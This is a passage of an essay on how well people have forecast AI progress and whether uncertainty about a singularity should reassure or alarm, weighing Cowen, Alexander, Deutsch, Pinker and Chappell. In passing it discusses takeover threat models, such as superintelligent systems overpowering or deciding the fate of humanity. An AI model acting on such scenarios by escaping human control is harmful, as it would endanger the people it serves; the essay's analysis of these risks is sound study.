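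Some people expect growth to follow the 1960 curve again in another form. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, treated the equation as a feedback loop in which more people produce more technology, which supports more people. The loop broke when population growth slowed. Alexander suggested that AI could restore it by turning money into researchers, so that growth could accelerate again without more births. If he is right, economists may one day fit another curve that heads for infinity, but that growth would also have to slow eventually.

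### Dates for thinking machines

Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before the end of the twentieth century failed. But he claimed only that it was more probable than not, and a forecaster who gives 51% to something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.26, barely worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. Vinge was more confident in his window of 2005 to 2030. He was right that no such machine would arrive before 2005, and his forecast that one would arrive by 2030 has four years left to run.

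In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their predictions with events and judged that overall the researchers had been "just right".

Recent forecasts have changed quickly. The 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers both gave a date of about 2060 for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2023 survey gave 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). A shift of 13 years in one year suggests that the earlier date was not very firmly based.

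The answers also depended heavily on the wording. When the 2023 survey's questions were about occupations instead of tasks, the date for a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see how machines could be better and cheaper at every task almost seventy years before they could do every job, and at least one of these sets of answers must be badly wrong.

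Researchers' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

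Forecasts improved less than one might expect as the event approached. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

### The tournament of 2022

Surveys ask busy people for quick answers, whereas the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, took four months. Its 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons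 that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

So far 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. On those about AI, both groups underestimated progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
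|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same advance in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, but that calculation assumes the outcomes were independent. A forecaster who gave the advance a 5% or 10% chance would have been unlucky on every question at once. Alexander reports that, for reasons like this, some experts doubt that forecasters have a special problem with AI.

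That defence weakens each time the same error recurs. Between 2021 and 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a separate experiment with forecasts of AI test scores. The actual score on the MATH test fell "in the far right tail" of what experts and superforecasters had predicted, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Machine learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters' were again too low. Forecasters who have underestimated the pace of progress for several years, and expect to revise their forecasts in the same direction next year, ought to make that revision now.

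The same people in the tournament expected too much of green technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. So we can't correct forecasts of a new technology by assuming that it will arrive sooner than forecasters think.

Another result gives reason to doubt that skilled people can see changes coming. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities. Both rules do well until something breaks the pattern, as people expect a singularity to do.

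### The newest scorecards

The institute now runs a standing panel called LEAP, which collects regular forecasts about AI from experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd, a writer on AI who joined in August 2025, has scored his own answers and other people's against events up to October 2026:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026, more than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
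| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the time it would take a person | Most expected three hours by the end of 2026 | Three hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI help | Most expected 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters expected $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

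Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd might be expected to favor these conclusions, because he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but he also finds fault with his own numbers.

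He attributes them to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often made forecasts between the old trend and the new one. This is the reference class problem again, since the data alone don't determine how far back to start the trend line.

His other mistake was to think in percentage points. Suppose an AI system scores 2% on a test and the odds of a correct answer double every four months. After four months it scores about 4%. Someone who adds two points every four months will predict 14% after two years, but six doublings of the odds take the score to about 57%.

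Older models that derived dates from computing power made a similar error. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a finding that two of the best known, Ajeya Cotra's and Tom Davidson's, underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms).

### A scenario with dates

By contrast, the most detailed recent forecast predicted faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own forecast by calculating, for each measurable prediction, how fast progress was compared with the scenario. Their overall estimate for 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary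 update in July 2026 raised it to about 75%, and Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event it places two years after publication would happen about three years and one month after publication. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that, at this pace, the progress from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

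Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the scenario's forecast was 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. Respondents to a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were also too optimistic about that test, expecting 88% by the end of the year, when the result was 81%.

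One of the grades depends on which version of the forecast we use. The length of programming task that AI can complete is growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that its authors originally published, which contained an error. They disclosed this, but people who grade their own predictions have some freedom to choose the comparison, and more freedom when the predictions are qualitative. The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace.

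Events have moved at three-quarters of the speed the scenario predicted, which makes it a good forecast for this subject. But Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade only its predictions about the lead-up to superintelligence. The part most readers remember, in which superintelligent systems decide what becomes of humanity, cannot be graded yet.

### Are capabilities still ahead of the trend?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, it gave Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, a record score of 174, up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the five-point gain equals a little over four months of progress, and the new score was above the trend. Six days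 later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's next model had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks that such charts measure the wrong thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. He asked how long a task could be before AI's success rate fell below 80%. Estimates from test scores were 33 times longer than the figure for real work at OpenAI and 41 times longer than at Google. The *AI 2027* scenario's estimate was more than 100 times too high for both companies.

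Naam and Todd can both be right. The forecasters on Todd's list predicted test scores, and the actual scores were higher. Test tasks are self-contained and easy to mark, while the tasks researchers give AI systems at work are messier. Naam's figures are therefore a weak objection to the claim that people underestimated progress on tests, but a stronger one to using those tests to predict when superintelligence will arrive. The gap between performance on tests and performance at work has to close before AI can do the research that is supposed to drive an intelligence explosion.

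### Capabilities and consequences

Most people want to know how a singularity would affect them, which is very different from how well AI will score on tests. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made predictions of both kinds in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the next five years. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sorted these predictions by subject and found that the technical ones were mostly right and the political and cultural ones mostly wrong.

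Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that would write notes to themselves as they reasoned, then agents and teams of agents. He was also roughly right about how much computation the largest training run of 2024 would use. But he expected a great wave of AI propaganda, and propaganda increased less than he feared. He also expected AI censorship and personalised feeds to sort people into bubbles and the internet to split into separate ideological zones, but the split didn't happen. Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, which predicted that China would bring its AI companies together under central control by the middle of 2026, whereas they still compete with one another.

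Nardo's explanation is that forecasters of technology can extend a straight line on a graph, but no such line exists for what voters or governments will do. I would add that people respond to forecasts and to the events they describe. Birth rates changed while demographers were worrying about them. A government that expects a wave of propaganda may act to prevent it, whereas predicting a high score on a mathematics test doesn't make the test harder.

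A single author's record is weak evidence, and some results point the other way. Todd reports that most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and so far they have been right. This is little evidence that anyone understands how AI affects the economy, because someone who knew nothing about AI and always predicted "no change" would also have been right. Forecasters again guessed too low when the question was about the revenue of AI companies, which was changing fast.

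Several research teams have looked for signs of the technological unemployment that Vinge expected. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, August 2026) found that among US workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 report on Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

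These findings are compatible. They come from different countries, and a gap between two groups of workers doesn't show how many jobs have disappeared, because some people will have moved from exposed jobs into other ones. In Canada, something other than AI was plainly reducing youth hiring in jobs that AI can hardly affect, so not every fall in youth hiring can be blamed on AI. The Canadian result doesn't rule out a smaller additional effect from AI.

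Scoring a forecast about AI's effects requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI, and that estimate can be as uncertain as the forecast. Economists can therefore disagree about what AI has already done to employment, whereas nobody disputes that an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. This is a separate reason to think effects are harder to forecast than capabilities. Forecasters improve by finding out that they were wrong, and on questions about effects they may wait years for a clear answer or never get one.

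### Past the end of the record

Most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's performance on tests would improve, though a few forecasts, such as *AI 2027*, have overestimated it. Anyone who planned to wait because the experts' dates were far away now has less reason to do so. But a forecaster who expects a system to arrive later than it does isn't necessarily too optimistic or too pessimistic about what it will do.

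*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) sorts experts' expectations into three views. On the dominance view, whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to overpower everyone else. On the extinction view, people will lose control of it and probably die out. On the replacement view, AI will take over many jobs while the economy and the system of states stay recognisable. Two of the paper's four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns for restrictions on superintelligence, but the classification doesn't depend on their conclusions.

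People who hold the replacement view typically expect slower progress than people who hold the other views, so the rapid gains of the past two years are some evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the gains carry over from tests to ordinary work. People who hold the dominance and extinction views largely agree about the speed of progress but disagree about whether anybody could control the result, so correct forecasts about mathematics tests would not help decide between those two views.

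AI systems may provide a better way to study how forecasting skill declines on unfamiliar questions. Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, although they too have underestimated AI progress. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and all forecasts about the aftermath of a singularity are conditional on it happening.

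The institute is now testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and play on, as many times as they like. This lets them see the range of outcomes and check forecasts about causes, which is impossible with a single real history. They could use such a game to measure how much less accurate a forecaster is on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They can't use it to measure how much accuracy a forecaster would lose if the rules changed, because *Freeciv* has the same rules in every replay.

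## Is unpredictability a reason not to be afraid?

Some people find it reassuring that nobody has a record of forecasting what happens after a singularity. They reason that if nobody can foresee the aftermath, nobody has good grounds to expect a disaster. But being afraid can mean feeling an emotion such as dread, thinking that something terrible is likely, or holding back as a policy, for example by slowing AI development.

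People can have any of these without the others. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Chappell imagines living near a nuclear power station. He would put the chance of a catastrophic failure in his lifetime at less than one in a thousand and would worry more about dying in a car crash, but he would still want the station to have safety engineers. Many nervous flyers, by contrast, feel dread but board the plane because they know it is very safe.

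### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known version of the argument in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023), published in March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4's release. He wrote that nobody had any real idea of the changes that printing, fire or fossil fuels would bring, and concluded that nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term effects of radical technologies. He therefore argued for "radical agnosticism" about AI and considered every specific scenario, including human extinction, pretty unlikely.

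Cowen also tries to explain why so many people disagree. He argues that destruction is easier than creation, and easier to describe. It is hard to imagine from scratch how a world with advanced AI would work, but one word, "boom!", is enough to describe a disaster. So the longer people argue, the gloomier they get, and Cowen thinks they talk themselves into "an illusion of predictability".

In the rest of the essay, Cowen argues that "we should take the plunge" with AI. Printing helped to bring about the Wars of Religion and spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but he thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He also thinks Americans can't keep the calm of recent decades, because it depended on American power, which is under strain, and on a lack of radical technological change, which AI is ending. If the United States waited, he argues, it might just get "a more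 Chinese version" of the same problem.

Cowen expects AI to cause a lot of harmful disruption, and he has funded some work on aligning it. But in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (May 2023), he shared a summary of an interview in which he argued that people worried about AI need a more convincing case. He also thought they were too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state because of a risk that is far from certain.

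But he doesn't stay agnostic throughout the essay. He writes that the good effects of AI will considerably outweigh the bad, which he can't know if nobody can predict such things. Justin Weinberg noted in Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* that it is already a bold prediction to say that AI will upend most people's lives and be as unpredictable in its effects as fire. Noah Smith (2023) praised the essay but disputed its premise about recent decades, because he thought radical technological change had been under way for more than ten years.

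Cowen's history is also too sweeping. Discussing a 1950 *Popular Mechanics* article about life in 2000, Weinberg credited futurists of that period with anticipating video calls and the spread of plastics. They did not foresee how odd it would seem to leave all the shopping and cleaning to "the housewife of 2000". A reader thought Weinberg was too generous, because the article had her cleaning waterproof furniture with a hose. Still, the futurists got some things right, and some people also foresaw part of what printing would do. By the 1480s the archbishop of Mainz, Gutenberg's city, was trying to censor printed translations because he feared how ordinary readers would interpret them.

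### "Therefore, it'll be fine"

Scott Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to argue that a situation is completely uncertain and therefore will be fine. Alexander compared AI to a 100-mile-long alien starship that astronomers have spotted approaching Earth. We would have no idea what would happen, but that would hardly be a reason to stop worrying. He tried three ways to turn Cowen's essay into a better argument and rejected them all.

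Perhaps Cowen meant that almost nothing threatens to wipe out humanity, so we should assume AI won't until somebody produces strong evidence that it will. Alexander answers that we have no base rate for alien starships, and that different reference classes suggest different answers for AI. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions, but by his count more intelligent human species have wiped out their predecessors about a dozen times. Cowen gives no reason to prefer one comparison to the other.

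Even the comparison with inventions is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose we know only that humanity has survived 100 inventions, and we began by treating every possible level of risk as equally likely. The calculation that gives an 11/12 chance of another head after ten heads in a row then gives a 1/102 chance, or about 1%, that the next invention causes extinction. The starting assumption is arbitrary, but the record can't rule out a risk of that size. If every invention had carried a 1% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had a 37% chance of surviving all 100. The record is also weaker evidence of safety because nobody would be left to observe it if an invention had caused extinction.

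Alexander next guesses that Cowen was counting possible futures. If there are 100 possibilities and extinction is only one of them, it might seem to have a 1% chance. This is close to what Cowen wrote, since he stressed that all the possibilities are distant. But by the same method, we could lower our estimate of the danger from the starship just by thinking of more harmless stories about it, such as that the aliens are scientists or missionaries, or want to buy some uranium and leave. The method works only if all the stories are equally likely, and nothing guarantees that.

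Satellite operators face a similar puzzle, which *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* describes. As tracking data get worse, the calculated chance of a collision rises at first, but then it falls, as if ignorance made satellites safer. Engineers call this probability dilution. Suppose that two satellites will collide if they pass within 20 metres of each other, and the best estimate is that they will miss by 200 metres:

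| Typical error in the estimate, in each direction | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|
| 50 metres | about 0.003% |
| 140 metres | about 0.4% |
| 2 kilometres | about 0.005% |

The last figure is arithmetically correct. With an error of two kilometres, the satellites could pass each other at a wide range of distances, nearly all of them too great for a collision. An operator who knows so little should think a collision unlikely, but should also want better data before relying on that estimate, because better data could easily raise the figure.

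Vague knowledge lowers the chance we should assign to a collision because a collision is a small target in a large space. Vagueness about AI is therefore reassuring only if extinction, rather than survival, is the small target. Cowen treats extinction as one of very many scenarios. Many people who worry about AI think that humans can live only in rather unusual conditions, and that most things a superintelligence might want would not preserve those conditions. To them, the less we know about its aims, the worse our prospects look. Neither side can settle this by pointing to uncertainty, because each relies on a theory about what most possible futures are like.

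Alexander also considers the rule that a danger should be given no chance of happening until somebody proves it. He recalls that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors said there was "no evidence" that the virus spread between people, before anyone had done the studies. This rule gives no grounds for estimating how likely a danger is, and neither does the burden of proof that Narayanan and Kapoor place on people who want restrictions.

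Alexander's reply barely addresses Cowen's argument that standing still was impossible, which is different from arguing that everything would be fine. Alexander's label fits Cowen's step from "No one can foresee those futures!" to being unimpressed by the risk, but it doesn't fit the claim about standing still.

### Does total ignorance mean 50%?

Alexander ends with the 50% rule, which he defended again in 2024, and applies it to whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". The rule fails for rival claims about AI, as the betting argument showed, and it is problematic even for his own example.

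If you assign 50% to every statement you know nothing about, you give 50% each to "bloxors are greeblic", "bloxors are florbic" and "bloxors are both greeblic and florbic". The chance that exactly one of the first two statements is true is then 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5, which is zero. You are now certain that bloxors are greeblic if and only if they are florbic, even though you started with no information.

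If you refuse to apply the rule to "both" because it combines two claims, then the rule works only for simple statements, and "AI will cause human extinction" isn't one. It is true only if somebody builds a sufficiently capable system, the system acts in a way that kills everyone, and nobody stops it.

Giving extinction a 50% probability is also a way of counting futures, with two on the list instead of 100. *On Having No Clue* points out that the usual defence of equal probabilities is circular, because people justify them by saying that they divided up the possibilities sensibly, and justify the division by saying that the possibilities are equally likely. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, similarly complains that people who adopt such principles normally confuse risk with uncertainty, which Knight distinguished.

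Alexander doesn't apply the rule to AI himself. He put the chance of extinction at 33% after thinking about the question a lot. He uses the rule mainly to challenge others, arguing that anyone whose estimate is far from 50% must be relying on something besides uncertainty and should explain what it is. That demand is fair, but it also applies to anyone who says 50%.

### Why gloomy stories might come too easily

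Cowen's explanation of pessimism resembles an older one by the physicist David Deutsch. Deutsch distinguishes predictions, which follow from a good explanation of how something works, from prophecies, which claim to know things that depend on knowledge nobody has yet created. He told Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that somebody forecasting the world's energy supply in 1900 would have left out nuclear power. Even if a magician had told them about it, they might have predicted no global warming and been wrong again, because they couldn't have foreseen the movement that turned people against nuclear power.

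This is Popper's argument about future discoveries, and Deutsch adds that prophecy is biased towards pessimism because people can often foresee a problem but not a solution that nobody has thought of. The population doomsday predicted in 1960 is a partial example. Von Foerster's equation showed the problem clearly and left out the smaller families that did most to avert it. The example is only partial because smaller families hardly required a new idea.

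However, people can't foresee new dangers either. The forecaster of 1900 who left out nuclear power stations would also have left out hydrogen bombs. Prophecy is biased towards pessimism overall only if unforeseeable solutions will outweigh unforeseeable problems, and that is itself a claim about future knowledge. People discussing one of Deutsch's talks in *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* also objected that if you know your estimates are too gloomy, you should make them more optimistic until you no longer know which way they are wrong.

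Deutsch does have a reason to expect solutions to win. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn in which a white ball is harmless and a black one destroys civilisation. Deutsch replies that every white ball we draw reduces the number of black ones, since knowledge, especially of fundamental science, protects people even from dangers they haven't discovered. He adds that many civilisations would have survived with slightly better farming or hygiene, and that none has died from creating too much scientific knowledge.

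That last point is weaker than it sounds, because science has given people the means to destroy a whole civilisation only since the 1940s. Deutsch rejects counting past cases as a way to learn about the future, so he offers the count mainly to people who accept that method. His claim about white balls is more interesting, but it assumes that the people in danger will have the knowledge. After a singularity, machines may have most of it, and they would use it to protect us only if they wanted to.

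In *The Principle of Optimism*, an extract from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch describes optimism as a way of explaining failure, "not prophesying success". In his view, people fail because they did not know enough in time. He tells the story of a condemned prisoner who wins a reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. In that year the king might die, the horse might die, or the prisoner might think of a convincing conjuring trick. Deutsch says the list of possible escapes is infinite and only one of them has to work.

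But even an infinite list of possible escapes can add up to a very small chance of getting out. If the most likely escape has a one in 1,000 chance of working, and each further one is half as likely to work as the one before, the chance that any of them works is at most one in 500. The prisoner therefore has good reason to be frightened, even while being right to keep looking for a way out.

### How much to allow for the bias

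If Cowen and Deutsch are right that gloomy stories about AI come too easily, a persuasive story is weak evidence, because people might well find it persuasive even if no catastrophe were coming. Vinge's symptoms were weak evidence for the same reason. If you start with a 5% credence in catastrophe and hear an argument that would be just as likely to convince you whether or not a catastrophe was coming, you should stay at 5%.

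If such arguments have raised someone's credence to 50%, they may therefore need to lower it a lot. But correcting for the bias only returns them to the credence they had before they heard the arguments, and they need some other reason to go lower.

They also need evidence about how large the bias is. In a 2018 essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker reports research showing that the more ways people can imagine bad things happening, the more likely they think bad things are. He adds that commentators who spread fear seem serious, while calm ones seem naive.

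Other biases work in the opposite direction. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow* accuses Pinker himself of normalcy bias, because he treats the small role of biological weapons in war since the 1972 treaty as a reason to think they will never threaten humanity's existence. People who build AI or invest in it also have obvious motives for expecting it to go well. As far as I know, nobody has measured the net effect of these biases.

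### Learning only from experience

Some people defend Cowen by appealing to the 18th-century philosopher David Hume. Hume held that we learn what causes what only from experience, so nobody could have worked out by reason alone that fire burns. Nobody has experience of a superintelligence, so on this view a long argument about what one would do deserves little trust, even if its steps fit together. In his essay "Of Commerce", Hume advised people not to "connect too long a chain of consequences together", because something was sure to upset it. Cowen makes much the same complaint when he jokes about "a nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories".

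Hume's defenders also apply his theory to the machines. If knowledge comes from observing the world, a superintelligence couldn't work out how to overpower humanity by thinking alone. It would need experiments and good data, which take time. This is a real objection to scenarios in which everything happens within days, but a weaker one to scenarios that take years or in which people give the system laboratories.

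This is a good reason to prefer tests on existing AI systems to armchair arguments, and to doubt anybody who is nearly certain of extinction. But it doesn't support a low credence, since nobody has any experience of a superintelligence turning out to be safe either. Taking Hume seriously should move people away from very low estimates as well as very high ones. Somebody who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance, but thinks there is a 10% chance they will soon have good reason to raise that to 5%, is being inconsistent, because the second possibility alone contributes 0.5% (10% of 5%).

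Experience can also support a prediction about something that has never happened. Nuclear engineers can tell from a reactor's design that it could melt down, even if no one has built one like it, because they have tested the physics on other things. So anyone who wants to dismiss an argument about AI on Hume's grounds has to check which parts of it experience supports.

### The costs of fear

Pinker's essay is mostly about fear as an emotion and a policy. He argues that false alarms can be catastrophic. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and American leaders justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq by citing the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. People also have limited money and attention, and Pinker thinks exotic dangers distract them from climate change and nuclear war.

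His greatest worry is fatalism. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of the people who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that fear made them turn inwards, because people who already distrust the wider world may also be more likely to expect it to collapse.

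Pinker's favourite example of a false alarm is the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail when the year changed from 99 to 00. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, yet many countries and small businesses that did nothing had no trouble either. Some of them may have been using software that had already been fixed, so the comparison doesn't quite prove that the repairs were a waste.

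Physics World describes the reverse of the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, used "unknown unknowns" to justify invading Iraq, and opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a huge particle accelerator, made a similar appeal to have it shut down. They argued that because nobody could be sure what might happen, people should act as if there were evidence of danger, but ignorance doesn't justify alarm any more than it justifies calm.

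The harms Pinker lists are reasons to be careful about spreading fear, but they don't show that any particular danger is small. He accepts this. He writes that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real, and calls his essay "not a call to complacency but the opposite". He ranks AI low because he predicts that an intelligence people have designed need not want to dominate anyone, and that people clever enough to build one would test it before putting it in charge. Those predictions may be right, but he can't defend them by saying that the future is unpredictable.

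### Going ahead is a policy too

Cowen imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He replies that we are already leaving the ground, because the old stability is ending whatever we do about AI. His reply shows that some uncertainty is unavoidable, but not that every course of action is equally dangerous, since a passenger who has to fly eventually can still wait for a better plane.

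Cowen opposes waiting because he thinks that China would take the lead and that no international agreement is possible. These are forecasts about what governments will do, a subject on which even people who are good at forecasting AI have often been wrong. He may be right about China, but he is relying on a forecast, like everyone else.

There are also more than two choices. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared the debate to the one over COVID-19, when some people wanted permanent lockdowns and others wanted to let the virus spread. He thought the better answer was to develop vaccines as fast as possible and take milder precautions in the meantime, and he wanted a similar crash programme for aligning AI. Cowen, who has paid for alignment research himself, could support that and still favour going ahead with AI development.

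People who want to hold back must also defend their policy, and many rely on some form of the precautionary principle. The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb favours a version in which anyone who proposes an action with a suspected risk of severe public harm must show with near certainty that it is safe. He intends the rule for "ruin", a loss from which nobody can recover, such as a gambler losing everything or a species dying out.

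Deutsch calls avoiding everything not known to be safe "blind pessimism", and proceeding as if nothing bad could happen "blind optimism". Forrester (2019), in *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper*, uses Deutsch's ideas to argue that the precautionary principle assumes that what we do now is basically all right. But our present knowledge might contain a fatal mistake that we might need new knowledge to find. He points to the Black Death, which killed between 30% and 60% of Europeans and was not caused by technology.

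A strict precautionary principle forbids us to build AI if it might cause a catastrophe, but it also forbids us to abstain if AI might help us stop the next plague. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the principle as a complete rule, but it doesn't make the two dangers equal. We still have to compare them, which requires some idea of how likely each one is.

### What an agnostic should believe

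Chappell calls himself an agnostic about such risks, and reaches a very different conclusion from Cowen's. Since he doesn't know which way of estimating the danger is best, he spreads his credence over several. Suppose you are 80% confident in an approach that puts the risk at 0.01%, 15% confident in one that puts it at 1%, and 5% confident in one that puts it at 20%. Your overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.01% + 0.15 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.2%. Most of that comes from the third approach, even though you think it is probably wrong.

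Chappell thinks anything from about 0.1% to 5% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind this century. He leans towards 1%, but admits that the numbers are basically made up. He could ignore the risk only if he were almost certain that all the gloomier approaches were mistaken, so he regards complete complacency as the extreme position.

The weakness of this method is that a frightening theory can dominate the result even if it has little support. Someone could invent a theory on which *failing* to build AI leads to catastrophe, give it 5%, and reach the opposite conclusion about what to do. So the agnostic has to give reasons for the weights and can't include a theory just because it is conceivable.

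Chappell later shortened his case in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026). He argued that there is at least a 1% chance that somebody will build a superintelligence within five years, and that we can't be confident humanity would survive it for long, so we should investigate the danger and take precautions. A commenter replied that the chance in any one decade is far below 1%, because current systems lack abilities that a superintelligence would need and the missing breakthrough could be a long way off. But to put the chance that low, the commenter has to be almost sure that current methods won't produce a superintelligence, and AI's progress since January 2026 makes that harder to believe. The commenter also argued that safety research on machines that don't exist yet achieves very little, which would be an objection even if the danger were large.

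An agnostic can reasonably feel calm about any particular story of how AI kills everyone, because a detailed story is very unlikely to come true as told. An agnostic also has good reason to distrust people who are nearly certain of extinction or of a golden age. But unpredictability doesn't make the overall chance of disaster small enough to ignore, and a person who puts that chance at 1% still has to find out what precautions would cost and whether they would work.

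## Does unpredictability make early preparation more worthwhile?

Preparing early for a singularity means doing safety research, testing safeguards or passing laws before anyone knows when superintelligence will arrive or what it will do. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Damien Broderick urged people to start early. He warned that if they put off analysing the path to a singularity because it seemed too frightening or too silly, "we'll lose the chance to keep our hands on ...". He expected the curve of progress to steepen only later, which left some time for hard thinking and public debate.

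Broderick's warning would still apply if everyone knew the date. A stronger claim is that ignorance makes early preparation more valuable. Whether that is true depends on what people don't know.

### Not knowing how bad it will be

Suppose the loss from an event is the square of its severity, so that doubling the severity quadruples the loss. If the severity is certain to be 2, the loss is 4. If it is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the average severity is still 2, but the loss is either 0 or 16. The expected loss is then 8, twice what it would be without the uncertainty.

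A precaution also becomes more valuable, by an amount that depends on how it works. A precaution that halves the severity saves 3 in the certain case, where the loss falls from 4 to 1, and an average of 6 in the uncertain case, where it saves 12 half the time. One that lowers the severity by 1 saves 3 in the certain case and an average of 3.5 in the uncertain case.

Many harms grow faster than their causes. A hospital that copes with twice its usual number of patients may collapse under four times the usual number. But the loss from a singularity has a ceiling, at least for people alive today, which it reaches if everyone dies. Suppose a severity of 2 is enough to kill everyone, so the loss can never exceed 4. The even chance of a severity of 0 or 4 then gives an average loss of 2, half the loss from a certain severity of 2. Uncertainty adds a chance of something worse if your best guess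 is a mild disruption, but it can only add a chance of survival if your best guess is extinction.

### Not knowing when

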